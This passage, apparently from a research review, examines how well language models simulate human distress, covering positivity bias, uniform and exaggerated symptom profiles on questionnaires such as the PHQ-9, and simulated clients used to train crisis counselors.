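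Psych-201's other domains contain some relevant experiments, including studies of anxiety and the wish for immediate rewards, of depression and learning, of catastrophizing and risk-taking, and of paranoia during the COVID-19 pandemic. Binz and colleagues did not report separate results for these studies or for participants with a diagnosis. They repeated the test of personal details on developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behavior, and the details still didn't improve predictions.

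Anyone with access to the dataset could look for an effect of distress. The useful figure would be a difference between two gaps:

extra loss = (assistant's NLL − base model's NLL) among distressed people − (assistant's NLL − base model's NLL) among calm people

If assistants predict everyone 0.05 worse, the extra loss is zero and the drop in accuracy is unrelated to distress. If they predict calm people 0.05 worse and very anxious people 0.15 worse, the extra loss is 0.10, and post-training has harmed predictions of anxious people more. An average over all the experiments could easily hide this. If one experiment in twenty had a gap of 1.0 and the rest had 0.06, the average d would still be about 0.11.

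Even a clear result would answer only part of the question. An anxious student choosing between two slot machines for points isn't in the same state as someone whose house is flooding, and most of these tasks record key presses, not what a frightened person says. The analysis also couldn't separate the effect of how post-training handles emotion from its other effects. An assistant might predict anxious people badly because post-training biases its predictions toward correct play.

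### Centaur

Post-training can also improve predictions. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model that an earlier project trained further on human choices from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better, by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even so, the gain is probably larger than the usual loss from instruction tuning.

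Judging from Centaur, the goal of training seems to matter more than the amount. A developer who restricted distress might recover some accuracy by training the model on records of what distressed people did, though nobody has tried this. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained fourteen small models on Psych-101 and chose base models, citing the Psych-201 finding that post-training makes models less like people.

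Centaur is much less convincing when it generates the choices in a session itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a task in which the better of two options changes partway through. People adapt to the change, but Centaur tends to repeat the same choice indefinitely.

This can happen even when a model scores well on prediction. If people repeat their last choice 90% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time, as long as it sees what each person really chose before. If it has to generate the choices itself, it will never switch. A model could likewise predict the next line of a real crisis call well and still write a poor call, since the transcript includes a real caller's sudden change of mood, but a model simulating the caller has to produce it. Psych-201 measures only how well a model predicts from real records, while most uses of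 simulated people require the model to generate the behavior itself.

### Positivity in simulated conversation

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models write 4,400 whole conversations among simulated people with assigned social roles, on topics that included government surveillance and a week without technology. They scored each message with VADER, a program that looks up how positive or negative each word is, adjusts for things like negation, and combines the results into a score from −1 to 1. They also ran it on two collections of human chats.

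Every model was more positive than the people in both collections, except OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which did not differ significantly from the people in one collection. The simulated people also used fewer words of disagreement and negation. In chats written by a small Llama model, the mood became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five, possibly because each cheerful message made the next more likely to be cheerful.

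It is harder to say how much more positive the models were. Bian and colleagues show the averages in a chart and report p-values below 0.0001, but with 178,824 simulated messages and 319,816 human ones, a gap of about one hundredth of a standard deviation would be enough to produce p-values that low if the messages were independent.

The problem is clearer in one of their sample chats, where five simulated people discuss the ethics of bringing back extinct species. They agree almost at once and end up planning a Saturday of wetland restoration with a first-aid station and a salsa playlist. The chat was written by o3, whose sentiment scores were among the closest to the human ones, so a word count can evidently miss a lot. A word count can also get the mood wrong, since "everyone will be happier without me" would probably score as positive.

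The human chats are a weak standard for how people talk in distress. In one collection, paid online workers made small talk while playing characters from five-sentence descriptions. In the other, they discussed articles and facts they had been given to read. Strangers doing this for money are likely to be polite, so the models may be even less like a family arguing over a funeral. But the humans and the models talked about different things in different formats, which could account for part of the difference between them. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their setting had no tension or shared goal.

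The researchers suspect that post-training caused the cheerfulness in these chats. In two datasets that developers use to teach models which replies people prefer, the highly rated replies were more positive than the low-rated ones. Such training could therefore push a model toward cheerfulness, but this doesn't show that it did so here. The raters were also judging an assistant's answers, and someone who likes a pleasant assistant may not want every character it plays to be pleasant.

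Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, made a more natural comparison, using real replies on X, Bluesky and a Reddit forum about politics. They had nine open models write replies in the style of particular users, then trained a classifier to tell the real replies from the simulated ones. Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, which fits the result from Psych-201. Even after the researchers tuned the prompts and picked the best of many replies, emotional tone still distinguished the simulated replies from the real ones. Toxicity (how rude or abusive a reply was) was one of the most useful clues on all three platforms.

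Base models may have the bias too. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to take part in a gambling study and rate, on a scale from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose up to £12. In the human version of the task, people rate gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly. So did the one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, whose fitted ratings for winning and losing £5 were about 41 and −32. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have learned this from ordinary language, which uses positive words more often than negative ones.

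The base-model result comes from a single earlier run with slightly different prompts, so the researchers treat it as preliminary. In the two models they tested further, the imbalance mostly disappeared or reversed when the model could rate many outcomes together. It was also largely absent when models chose between gambles. A simulated person may therefore understate how bad a loss would feel without making the wrong choice about it, at least when the loss is only a few pounds.

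Models playing patients can err in the opposite direction, by showing too much distress. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared models with human simulated patients, people who play a patient so that medical students can practice. Fear appeared in 2.6% of the human players' replies and was 6.9 percentage points more common in the models' replies. Sadness was 5.3 points more common in the models' replies. The human players were acting too, so they may have shown less distress than real patients would. Still, models clearly don't keep their default cheerfulness in every role, and restricting the distress these models expressed could have brought them closer to the human players.

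### Simulated reactions to upsetting events

Few studies have asked simulated samples directly about grief, trauma or fear. Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) came closest in *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*. They used GPT-4o-mini to create 537 simulated Americans and Canadians and had them post about two events from 2022, the US Supreme Court decision that overturned *Roe v. Wade* and the launch of the 988 suicide hotline. They compared the posts with the reactions real Facebook users had clicked on news about the same events.

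With only demographic details in the prompt, the posts showed fairly little emotion. Adding moral values, personality and cues about what each person should be feeling raised the average fear score for posts about the court decision from 0.06 to 0.46 and the sadness score from 0.10 to 0.57. Anger fell from 0.23 to 0.10, although it was a major part of the real reaction. The simulated people matched some of the real patterns by age and politics, but Marigliano and colleagues conclude that they expressed too little anger overall.

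A model can therefore express sadness and still express too little anger. Its forecast would then underestimate protest turnout, since angry people are more likely to join a protest and sad people may stay at home. The increases in fear and sadness are weaker evidence, because the prompt told the model what to feel. Facebook reactions also can't show whether the new level of fear was right, because there is no button for fear.

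Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, gave three models much more freedom, asking them to imagine being a person with a disability, such as blindness, cerebral palsy or depression, and to write a social media post introducing themselves. Real posts by disabled people on Reddit often expressed very negative emotions or used language that suggested depression. The models tended to tone down or leave out such content and to write something uplifting instead.

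People who write about their disability on Reddit may be unhappier than those who don't, and a request to introduce oneself encourages a cheerful tone. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are also old now. But nobody had told them to avoid distress. A researcher who used the models to find out what disabled people need would have learned too little about their problems, and might have concluded from the cheerful posts that they were doing well.

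## Simulated psychiatric patients and symptom questionnaires

When a prompt tells a model to play a patient with a named psychiatric illness, the model usually overstates the illness and gives nearly every patient the same symptoms. The cheerful posts about disability had the opposite problem, but the models that wrote them could choose what to mention. *The Average Patient* had 17 models answer standard symptom questionnaires as patients and compared the results with real people's answers. The models reported too much distress on average and their answers varied far too little, so raising or lowering distress across the board would not make them accurate.

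### The PHQ-9 and equal totals

The study's main questionnaire is the PHQ-9, the depression module of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Respondents rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) sets the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. In that study, 88% of people with major depression scored 10 or more, as did 12% of people without it.

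The total doesn't show which symptoms a person has. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, counted 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among 3,703 depressed outpatients, and 501 of those combinations belonged to one person each. The two invented patients below both score 18, which is moderately severe:

| Symptom | Uneven profile | Uniform profile |
|---|---|---|
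| Little interest or pleasure | 3 | 2 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | 3 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 2 |
| Appetite problems | 0 | 2 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | 3 | 2 |
| Trouble concentrating | 2 | 2 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 2 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **18** |

Many real patients are more like the first, who is exhausted and full of self-reproach but eats normally. The second has every symptom to a moderate degree.

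People with higher totals usually have more symptoms, so simulated patients who scored higher than real ones would answer "not at all" less often even if the model had the pattern of symptoms right. *The Average Patient* avoids this problem by comparing simulated and real people who have the same total. It measures variety by taking two people with equal totals and adding up how far apart their answers are on each question. The two patients in the table differ by 10 points, while two copies of the uniform patient would differ by 0.

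### Too many symptoms and too little variety

Each model received a one-line description of a person, such as someone living with moderately severe depression. It completed each questionnaire 50 times at each of four severities, then repeated this with a warning that questionnaires can detect exaggeration. The human answers came from eight samples. For the PHQ-9, these included 41,714 adults from a US health survey and 2,359 older people entering a depression trial in rural China.

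Among real people with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, the answers of two people with the same total differed by about 7 points on average. Two forms filled in by the same model differed by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Across all the questionnaires, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients. On the PHQ-9, simulated patients answered "not at all" 0 to 4.5% of the time, compared with 10 to 15% for real people with the same totals. At least 99% of simulated patients had all eight symptoms other than thoughts of death, compared with about half of the real people.

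The totals were also too high. The median was 12 for patients with a "mild" label, 17 for "moderate" and 21 for "moderately severe", each one band too high. The median for "severe" was 25, which is in the right band. When the researchers dropped the label and described only a mild effect on daily life, the two models they tested still exceeded the mild band in 94% and 98% of cases. The wording of the label therefore doesn't seem to explain the high totals, although a model could reasonably take "mild depression" to mean a mild case of a diagnosed illness, for which the usual threshold is 10.

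A distress restriction might bring these totals down without making the patients realistic. Lowering every answer in the uniform profile from 2 to 1 would give a total of 9, which counts as mild. The patient would still have all nine symptoms, including thoughts of death, whereas real people in the mild band had about five. Similarly, when the researchers let GPT-5-mini reason before answering, the share of its totals in the correct band rose from 52% to at least 98%, but about nine in ten of its patients with totals from 15 to 24 still had every symptom.

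*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) also reports both too much and too little distress. Keough described people to four inexpensive models by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, without naming an illness, and asked for statistically likely answers to an eight-question version of the PHQ-9. Among simulated people who were not transgender, 18.2% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of US adults. None of these 14,400 simulated people scored 20 or more, though about one adult in 170 does, so a health service that relied on them would expect too many patients and no severe cases.

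Severe cases were missing partly because Keough gave the models each description 30 times and asked what was likely, which favors middling answers. The average scores were still too high when Keough compared them with data from 2021 to 2023, so the rise in depression since the original survey years does not fully explain the excess. The experiment produced only sixteen severe scores, all for simulated transgender people, for whom there was no national survey figure to compare.

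### Why the patients are so alike

*The Average Patient* explains its results with an "average-patient hypothesis", which is that a model given only a label answers each question at the level typical of that label. For depression, that means answering 1 to everything for a mild case, 2 for a moderate one and 3 for a severe one, for totals of 9, 18 and 27. The models' medians were close to these totals for moderate and severe cases and higher for mild ones. When ten models answered the questions one at a time, their most likely answer matched the predicted level on 63–85% of questions. People's most common answer matched it on 48–56%.

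When simulated patients strongly favor the typical answer to each question, many of their completed forms will be identical. Suppose each of the nine answers has at most a 5% chance of differing from the typical one. The chance that at least one differs is then at most 9 × 5% = 45%, so at least 55% of the forms will be the same.

The typical patient doesn't have every possible symptom, however. On a questionnaire about bodily complaints, simulated patients reported fainting in 21% of cases, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. Fainting is an unusual complaint, so the models tended to leave it out. A clinician who practiced on such patients would constantly see textbook symptoms but too few unusual ones.

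It may seem unfair to expect variety from a one-line prompt. The researchers address this with an "information budget", which limits how much simulated patients can differ:

variety in the answers ≤ information from the descriptions that reaches the answers + randomness in each answer

The researchers measure all three in bits. Choosing among four severities supplies at most 2 bits. Choosing among 400 client descriptions supplies up to log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. But when the researchers gave the models 400 descriptions, only 43–68% of the answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97–98% for real people with the same totals. Much of the information in the descriptions therefore did not affect the answers.

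More randomness would make the simulated patients more varied, but it would not reproduce how symptoms go together in real people. For example, people who sleep badly tend to be tired as well, even when compared with others who have the same total score. When the researchers randomly changed the models' answers until the simulated patients varied as much as people, the correlations between the models' symptom patterns and the human pattern fell from between 0.13 and 0.61 to between 0.01 and 0.12.

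The researchers also tried several changes to the prompt. These are the medians for seven models:

| What the model received | Variety compared with real people | Totals in the right band |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line label | 16% | 39% |
| A label and a reminder that people differ | 29% | 48% |
| A label and a short biography | 23% | 47% |
| A target total instead of a label | 35% | 68% |
| Five real answer sheets from the right band | 48% | 83% |

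Detailed patient descriptions written with clinical psychologists reached 41%. Larger models were not reliably more varied, and none of the 52 combinations of model and prompt exceeded 57%. The study did not include the newest models, which could do better.

The prompt had a much larger effect on thoughts of death. Among patients with totals from 15 to 24, 42% of real people reported such thoughts. For the patients simulated by these seven models, the figure was 84–100% when the prompt gave only a label and 0–20% when it gave a counseling intake form. The same model can therefore greatly overstate or understate suicidal thinking, depending on a description that may not mention it.

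### Eating disorders and the missing middle

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, found a similar pattern in simulated patients based on published case reports. They had six models play five women from these reports, leaving the women's questionnaire scores out of the prompts. The models then completed a standard eating-disorder questionnaire, which gives an overall score from 0 to 6.

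For the most severe case, whose real score was 5.25, every model came within 0.43 points. For the least severe, whose real score was 2.64, the models scored 1.4 to 2.7 points too high. The models could portray someone healthy or very ill but had trouble with anyone in between, a gap Haase and colleagues call the "missing middle". When the models played a woman with no disorder, four of them scored between 0 and 0.27.

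Most of the error was in the scores for how patients felt. Average scores for restricting food varied by about 2 points between cases, which shows that the models used the descriptions. Scores for distress about weight and body shape stayed near the maximum for every patient. A limit on simulated distress that lowered these scores could make the milder cases more accurate, but the same reduction would make the severe case less accurate, because the models already had it nearly right.

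More detailed descriptions didn't help. The amount of description accounted for only 1% of the variation in overall scores, and four of the five models that Haase and colleagues tested in longer conversations drifted further from the real scores as the conversation continued. Each real score came from a single questionnaire, so measurement error could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to have pushed all six models' averages in the same direction.

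Some of the models' distress also depended on how the researchers asked about it. Without a character to play, GPT 5.4 answered 0 to every scored question in 47 of 50 runs and pointed out that it had no body. In the same runs, it wrote sample stories about food that included guilt after overeating, which a questionnaire alone would have missed. Other models rated these stories at 1.89 on average.

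### People who faked an injury

Haase and colleagues had no human actors for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether exaggeration is a fault of language models or happens when anyone plays a patient. *The Average Patient* offers some evidence from a study of university students, who completed a questionnaire on 20 post-traumatic symptoms, each scored from 0 to 4. Of these students, 69 had suffered a physical or psychological injury, and 46 were uninjured and answered honestly. Researchers asked the other 39, also uninjured, to fake an injury to get a tuition discount and assured them that nobody would find out. The models then played the same roles.

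The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. The 95% interval was 0.75 to 1.03, so there may have been no difference. When the models played an injured student, their highest ratio was 0.37. In a second calculation, which adjusted for the particular questions, the fakers used "not at all" somewhat less often than injured students, but were still closer to the injured students than any model was.

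The fakers' totals were also no higher than the injured students', whereas 15 of the 17 models raised their totals and chose "extremely" more often when asked to fake. A statistical classifier could distinguish 16 of the models from the injured students but could not distinguish the fakers from them. That test is weak because it matched each model's answers with only 14 to 24 different injured students.

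The people who faked injuries presumably didn't feel the symptoms they reported, so a person can portray a condition realistically without being in it, at least on a form. This gives some reason to hope that distress can be simulated without being felt, and it suggests that the models' exaggeration isn't an unavoidable part of acting.

But most of the fakers probably had some symptoms already, since the honest, uninjured students had a median total of 11.5 out of 80. A student who was sleeping badly before exams could have exaggerated that and answered "not at all" to questions about unfamiliar symptoms, which would produce a realistically uneven profile. A language model has no symptoms of its own to exaggerate. There were also only 39 fakers, all students, and faking answers on a questionnaire is probably easier than keeping up the pretense through an hour of conversation.

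### Testing an assessment agent

Developers use simulated patients to test assessment agents, AI systems that interview people and rate their symptoms. To see how uniform patients affect these tests, the researchers built a simple agent that asked one fixed question about each PHQ-9 symptom and then rated the transcript. They gave some simulated patients only a severity label and others a real person's nine answers from the US survey as private background, which the model had to put into words.

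The simulated patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms. An agent that always reported every symptom as present would be right 81% of the time, while the researchers' agent was right 96–98%. Patients with only a label lacked at most 0.3% of the symptoms, so the agent that always reported symptoms as present would be right at least 99.7% of the time. A developer who tested only on the label-only patients could release an agent that never recognizes when a symptom is absent.

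The labels also made the agent seem worse at judging severity. It placed 42–61% of patients with real profiles in the correct band, but only 20–26% of those with a label. Most of the extra errors came from patients who described themselves as sicker than their label indicated. Five graduate students without clinical training, who rated 64 of the transcripts, also placed more of the patients with real profiles correctly (56%) than those with a label (35%).

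Training a tool on simulated patients can cause more serious errors. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on simulated patients to predict from the first eight answers whether someone would report thoughts of death. Among real people who scored 5 to 9 on those questions, the model predicted that 0.4% would report such thoughts, but 6.3% did. Among those who scored 15 to 19, it predicted 73%, but 39% did. A clinic using the model would miss thoughts of death in many people whose depression looked mild. Adjusting the predictions with answers from 1,000 real people removed most of the error, but a developer without such data could not make this adjustment.

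### Giving the model a real profile

The real profiles also made the patients more varied. On the researchers' measure, patients with a label differed from one another by 0.4 to 1.0 points in the interviews. Patients with real profiles differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points, which is half to two thirds of the variety in the profiles themselves. Artificial profiles, generated by a statistical model fitted to survey answers, worked nearly as well and can be used when real ones are unavailable. With both kinds of profile, the patient's state comes from outside the language model, as it does in simulators that calculate distress separately.

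The models still exaggerated the symptoms they were given. When a profile said that a symptom occurred on "several days", the graduate students rated it as more frequent than that 75% of the time. Human raters may read too much into a complaint, but the wording probably contributed, since someone who mentions being tired can easily sound tired all the time.

In this experiment, the more accurate patients were also less distressed. Thoughts of death appeared in 75–98% of interviews with labeled patients and in 31% of interviews with patients based on real profiles, excluding Llama 3.3, whose answers on this question were incomplete. If simulated despair matters morally, using real profiles would remove much of it while improving accuracy. Some would remain, because some of the real people had thoughts of death and an accurate simulation would include those thoughts.

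### When a filter removes the answer

The cloud service running Llama had a self-harm filter that removed some of its answers. In interviews where Llama had only a severity label, the filter removed its answer to the question about thoughts of death in about 63 of 80 interviews (78.8%), so the researchers could not study that symptom in Llama's patients. Even if none of the other 17 patients reported such thoughts, the true rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 79%.

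The filter did not separate suicidal patients from the rest. In a small test, it blocked all four denials that repeated the wording of the question, such as a patient saying they had never thought of hurting themselves, but let through all four that avoided those words. Whether an answer got through therefore depended partly on phrasing, so counting the blocked answers as suicidal would have been a mistake too.

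The filter also removed answers to other questions in nine of the 80 interviews, and the researchers left those interviews out of their main results. When they put the interviews back and had the rater infer the missing answers, the variation among Llama's patients rose from 0.5–0.8 points to 0.9–1.2. Some of the increase may come from the rater's guesses, but the filter had probably also hidden some less typical patients.

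Keough used the eight-question version of the PHQ-9, which leaves out the question about thoughts of death, to avoid triggering safety refusals. The study therefore can't measure how often simulated people are suicidal.

Filtering Llama's answers at least left visible gaps in the transcripts. If the service had instead asked Llama to try again until an answer passed the filter, the transcripts would have looked complete, and most of the patients, including those with severe depression, would probably have seemed free of suicidal thoughts.

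## Simulated clients in crisis-counselor training

A simulated client who never admits to suicidal thoughts would be of little use for training crisis-line volunteers, who have to practice asking about them. Studies of simulated clients suggest that restricting distress would also deprive trainees of practice in comforting someone and repairing a mistake. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied only the client's distress. Trainees can learn from a fairly unrealistic client if they get good feedback, which might make up for part of the loss.

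### The Crisis Contact Simulator

The Trevor Project, a US suicide-prevention organization for LGBTQ young people, began training volunteers with simulated clients in 2021. Its Crisis Contact Simulator first played Riley, an anxious and depressed teenager in North Carolina. In December the organization added Drew, a 21-year-old transgender man in California whose coworkers harass him. By then, it had used the tool to train more than 1,000 counselors (The Trevor Project, 2021). Trainees held their first two practice conversations with the simulator and later ones with staff.

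Drew reveals his suicidal thoughts only if the trainee probes for them. *How chatbots are being used to train crisis counselors* (Metz, 2021) quotes Dan Fichter, the organization's head of AI, as saying that most trainees had probably never typed the words "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" The designers also added pauses of varying length, since a real young person might be switching between devices. Even the model's failures had some use. When a counselor asked Drew how it felt to talk to his boss, he answered "sorry, idk", and a trainee who gets that reply has to find another way to ask.

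There is little published evidence that the simulator worked. Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis* describes staff rating whether the simulator was sensible, specific and authentic and met its learning objective, but gives no scores. Two former Trevor Project employees later founded ReflexAI, which supplies similar clients to centers that answer the US crisis number, 988. Hepburn, in *Flight Simulators for Mental Health*, reports co-founder Sam Dorison's view that the Trevor Project's simulator made trainees more comfortable asking about suicide directly, but Dorison sells such simulators and offered no measurements.

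### What a calm client can't teach

A trainee can ask any simulated client about suicide, but a client who is never in despair will always answer no. The trainee then gets no practice in asking whether the person has a plan or has already acted on suicidal thoughts that day. A designer could let the client say yes calmly and factually, which would preserve part of the exercise but would not prepare the trainee well for hearing the same answer from someone terrified or ashamed. A self-harm filter like the one that removed Llama's answers would probably block even a calm yes.

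A restriction on simulating distress would affect silence and resistance less. Software can insert a pause before any reply, and a calm client can say "idk" or turn down advice. But people refuse advice for different reasons. Someone who thinks a suggestion is impractical may welcome a better one, while someone who thinks nothing will ever help may take another suggestion as a sign that the counselor isn't listening. A trainee who had practiced only with calm refusals might learn to respond to hopelessness with more suggestions.

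Repairing a mistake is the skill that depends most on the client's distress. A clumsy remark has to hurt or annoy the simulated client, and the trainee has to notice this and win back the client's trust. If nothing upsets the client, the trainee can't practice this and may not find out that the remark was clumsy.

### A client who was too easy to calm

Simulated clients can lack these reactions even when they are designed to be distressed. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) had 12 trained and experienced peer supporters in Singapore each hold a text conversation with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. Peer supporters offer emotional support but are not clinicians. The conversations averaged about 34 messages and half an hour. Six mental health professionals then each reviewed recordings of two conversations.

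On a scale of 1 to 7, the peer supporters gave the client's realism a median rating of 5, and the professionals gave it a median of 3.5. The supporter gave the higher rating in eight of the 12 conversations, including one that the supporter rated 7 and the professional rated 3. The people who most need training may therefore be the least likely to notice what is wrong with a simulated client. The sample was small, though, and reading a transcript is different from taking part in the conversation.

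The professionals described the client as "too perfect", "too helpful" and implausibly easy to calm. They did not expect someone in real distress to become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. In one conversation, the client asked for help outright and accepted the first suggestion. In another, it asked the supporter how they were doing. When one supporter replied poorly, a professional expected the client to be annoyed, but its displayed mood improved.

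A simulated client who agrees too readily can reinforce bad habits. One professional thought a supporter had mistaken the client's agreement for progress, when the client may only have been trying to please. The professionals also criticized several supporters for giving advice too early, and a client who readily accepts advice won't discourage this.

The simulated client did sometimes say serious things that a trainee could miss. It told one supporter that it wanted to "escape from all these", which Sim and colleagues cite as a possible sign of risk that called for more questions. A client kept out of distress would presumably never have said this, so the supporter's failure to follow up would have gone unnoticed.

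Some of the professionals' complaints had little to do with distress. They found the simulated client's replies too polished and detailed, and thought it brought up several problems too quickly. A designer could fix these faults without making the client more distressed. Their complaints about distress were that the client calmed down too fast, didn't dwell on its feelings and wasn't upset by bad replies. Nobody had restricted this client's distress, so these faults probably came from the model's training as an agreeable assistant, and a restriction would be likely to make them worse.

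The conversations may also have been too easy for the supporters. Average heart rate fell in nine of the 12 once the chat began, and by about two beats per minute across the whole group, although the supporters may have been nervous beforehand. Volunteers on a crisis line also have to manage their own alarm, and a client who is easy to calm gives them little practice at it.

### Students playing clients

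A comparison with human role-players found a similar tendency to move on too quickly. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, collected 64 German text chats in which a student counseled a fellow student who was playing a client. They compared these with 74 chats in which students counseled a client simulated by Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model. Both kinds of client worked from the same case studies. Software then classified each sentence by its purpose:

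| Share of that speaker's sentences | Student as client | Simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| Client explains or clarifies the problem | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Client discusses help or solutions | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Client closes the conversation | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Counselor reflects facts back to the client | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Counselor steers or structures the conversation | 23.2% | 12.2% |

The simulated clients readily disclosed the problem in their prompt and then turned to solutions. The students playing clients spent more of the conversation working out what was wrong, and their counselors asked more detailed follow-up questions, such as how a particular person had joined the client's circle of friends. The simulated clients' longer goodbyes explain only a little of this difference. Without the closing sentences, explaining the problem still made up 63% of what the students said and 52% of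 what the simulated clients said.

The difference in how much the counselors steered is harder to interpret. With human clients, some of the steering was practical, such as saying that the chat would last 60 minutes or proposing that they take turns typing. Some of the students who counseled simulated clients also came from a different university program, so the counselors may have differed as well as the clients.

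Rudolph and colleagues used software to label the purpose of each sentence, and did not measure distress. Their human clients were students acting out a case, who may have disclosed more readily than real clients would. Still, the professionals in Singapore made much the same complaint about a different model working in another language. Keeping simulated clients away from distress could well make them disclose even faster, since people often hold back what upsets them most.

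### What trainees learn from an imperfect client

Practice with unrealistic clients can still be useful, though practice without feedback can do harm. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested a training system called CARE on 94 novices. Each chatted with one simulated patient for 10 minutes, practiced with another for 20 minutes, and chatted with a third for 10 minutes. The researchers randomly chose who got AI feedback during practice. Software estimated how often each person used certain skills well in the first and last chats.

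Among novices who practiced without feedback, the share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Among those who got feedback, it rose by 5.4 points. That rise could be due to chance, but the 15-point difference between the two groups' changes is unlikely to be (d = 0.72). The feedback group also improved at asking questions (by 6.6 points) and at reflecting back what the patient had said (by 3.7 points). Those gains are less certain because the study made 21 comparisons and their p-values were 0.018 and 0.034. Unhelpful suggestions fell by nearly the same amount in both groups.

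Louie and colleagues attribute this to how the simulated patients responded. The designers had instructed the patients to be skeptical of suggestions, so the novices made fewer bad ones. But the patients responded the same way to empathetic and cold replies, so novices without feedback had little reason to keep up their empathy. The last patient was also less forthcoming, which may have led novices to ask questions instead of showing empathy. That could account for some of the decline, but not for the gap between the groups, because both groups met the same patient.

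This is a serious problem for a distress restriction, because a client who can't be distressed can't be comforted, and trainees would again see no benefit from empathy. But the feedback group did better with the same unresponsive patients, so good feedback might teach some of what a restricted client can't, at least over a single 75-minute session.

A simulated patient that resists because of a rule can also teach the wrong lesson. One participant noticed that the patient politely refused every suggestion, and said that most real people would eventually pretend to agree to make the counselor stop. Crisis counselors need to recognize feigned agreement, because a caller who gives it may be no safer than before.

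A later version of CARE had patients in greater distress. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) gave it to 25 graduate psychotherapy students, who spoke with the patients aloud. One sample instruction is for a voice that breaks as if the patient were holding back tears. One patient, Katrina, thinks about stepping in front of a bus or taking extra medication, and plays this down with jokes. The model is instructed to have her open up gradually if the therapist is patient and shows empathy, the skill that the novices had lost.

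A filter on expressed distress might let Katrina's jokes through but block the disclosure they lead to. The trainee would then keep hearing the jokes without learning that they were a warning sign.

The students completed 171 practice sessions over five weeks. In this micro-randomized trial, the system randomly assigned each student one of four review activities after every session. Students found it most useful to get AI feedback and then write about particular replies, rating this 5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for writing about the session in general without feedback. But they asked good questions less often in the session after their top-rated activity. The size of the difference in ratings is uncertain because students rated only 91 of the sessions and a software fault often hid the prompt for writing about the session in general. Even so, the activities trainees find useful can evidently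 differ from those that improve their measured skill.

### Confidence, skill and real callers

The novices who practiced without feedback became more confident in their listening and related skills, by 0.36 points on a 0-to-7 scale, while their empathy declined. The least skilled people also tended to overrate themselves the most. A study that measures only confidence therefore can't show that a simulated client has taught anyone to counsel better.

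That is a problem for much of the research on suicide, which relies on self-ratings. In an Israeli study, *Using GenAI to Train Mental Health Professionals in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), 43 professionals interviewed a simulated patient and received feedback. Their confidence in assessing suicide risk rose from 6.0 to 6.4 on an 11-point scale. Their willingness to treat suicidal patients rose from 4.76 to 5.00, which could be due to chance. The study had no control group, and people may rate themselves a little higher after any kind of practice.

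A simulator developed in Israel had a somewhat different effect on 20 nurses and nursing assistants in Montpellier. Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, had them write a safety plan with Sophie, a simulated patient recently in hospital after an aborted suicide attempt. A safety plan lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis. The participants' willingness to manage actively suicidal patients rose from 6.65 to 7.75 out of 10. Their confidence in writing a plan barely changed, but it was already high, and most had previous training. They rated the emotional challenge at 6.16 out of 10, so Sophie seemed to affect them. Nobile and colleagues did not assess the quality of the plans, and this study had no control group either.

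In another Israeli study, *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training* (2026), participants talked to Ido, a simulated 29-year-old colleague who was struggling after a traumatic event. The designers told the model not to reveal suicidal thoughts before the tenth turn or agree to get help before the twentieth. Three human raters scored 54 conversations on how well the participant had asked about suicide, persuaded Ido to seek help and referred him to it. The AI's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.72 but averaged 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale.

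The Ido study tested the scoring but did not examine whether anyone improved. Its method could help later studies measure skill with fewer resources, if they correct for the AI's tendency to score too high. One participant told Ido that things would gradually get easier and never asked about suicide, and the AI gave that conversation 3 out of 10. If a restriction had removed Ido's suicidal thoughts, the same conversation would have looked like kind and adequate support.

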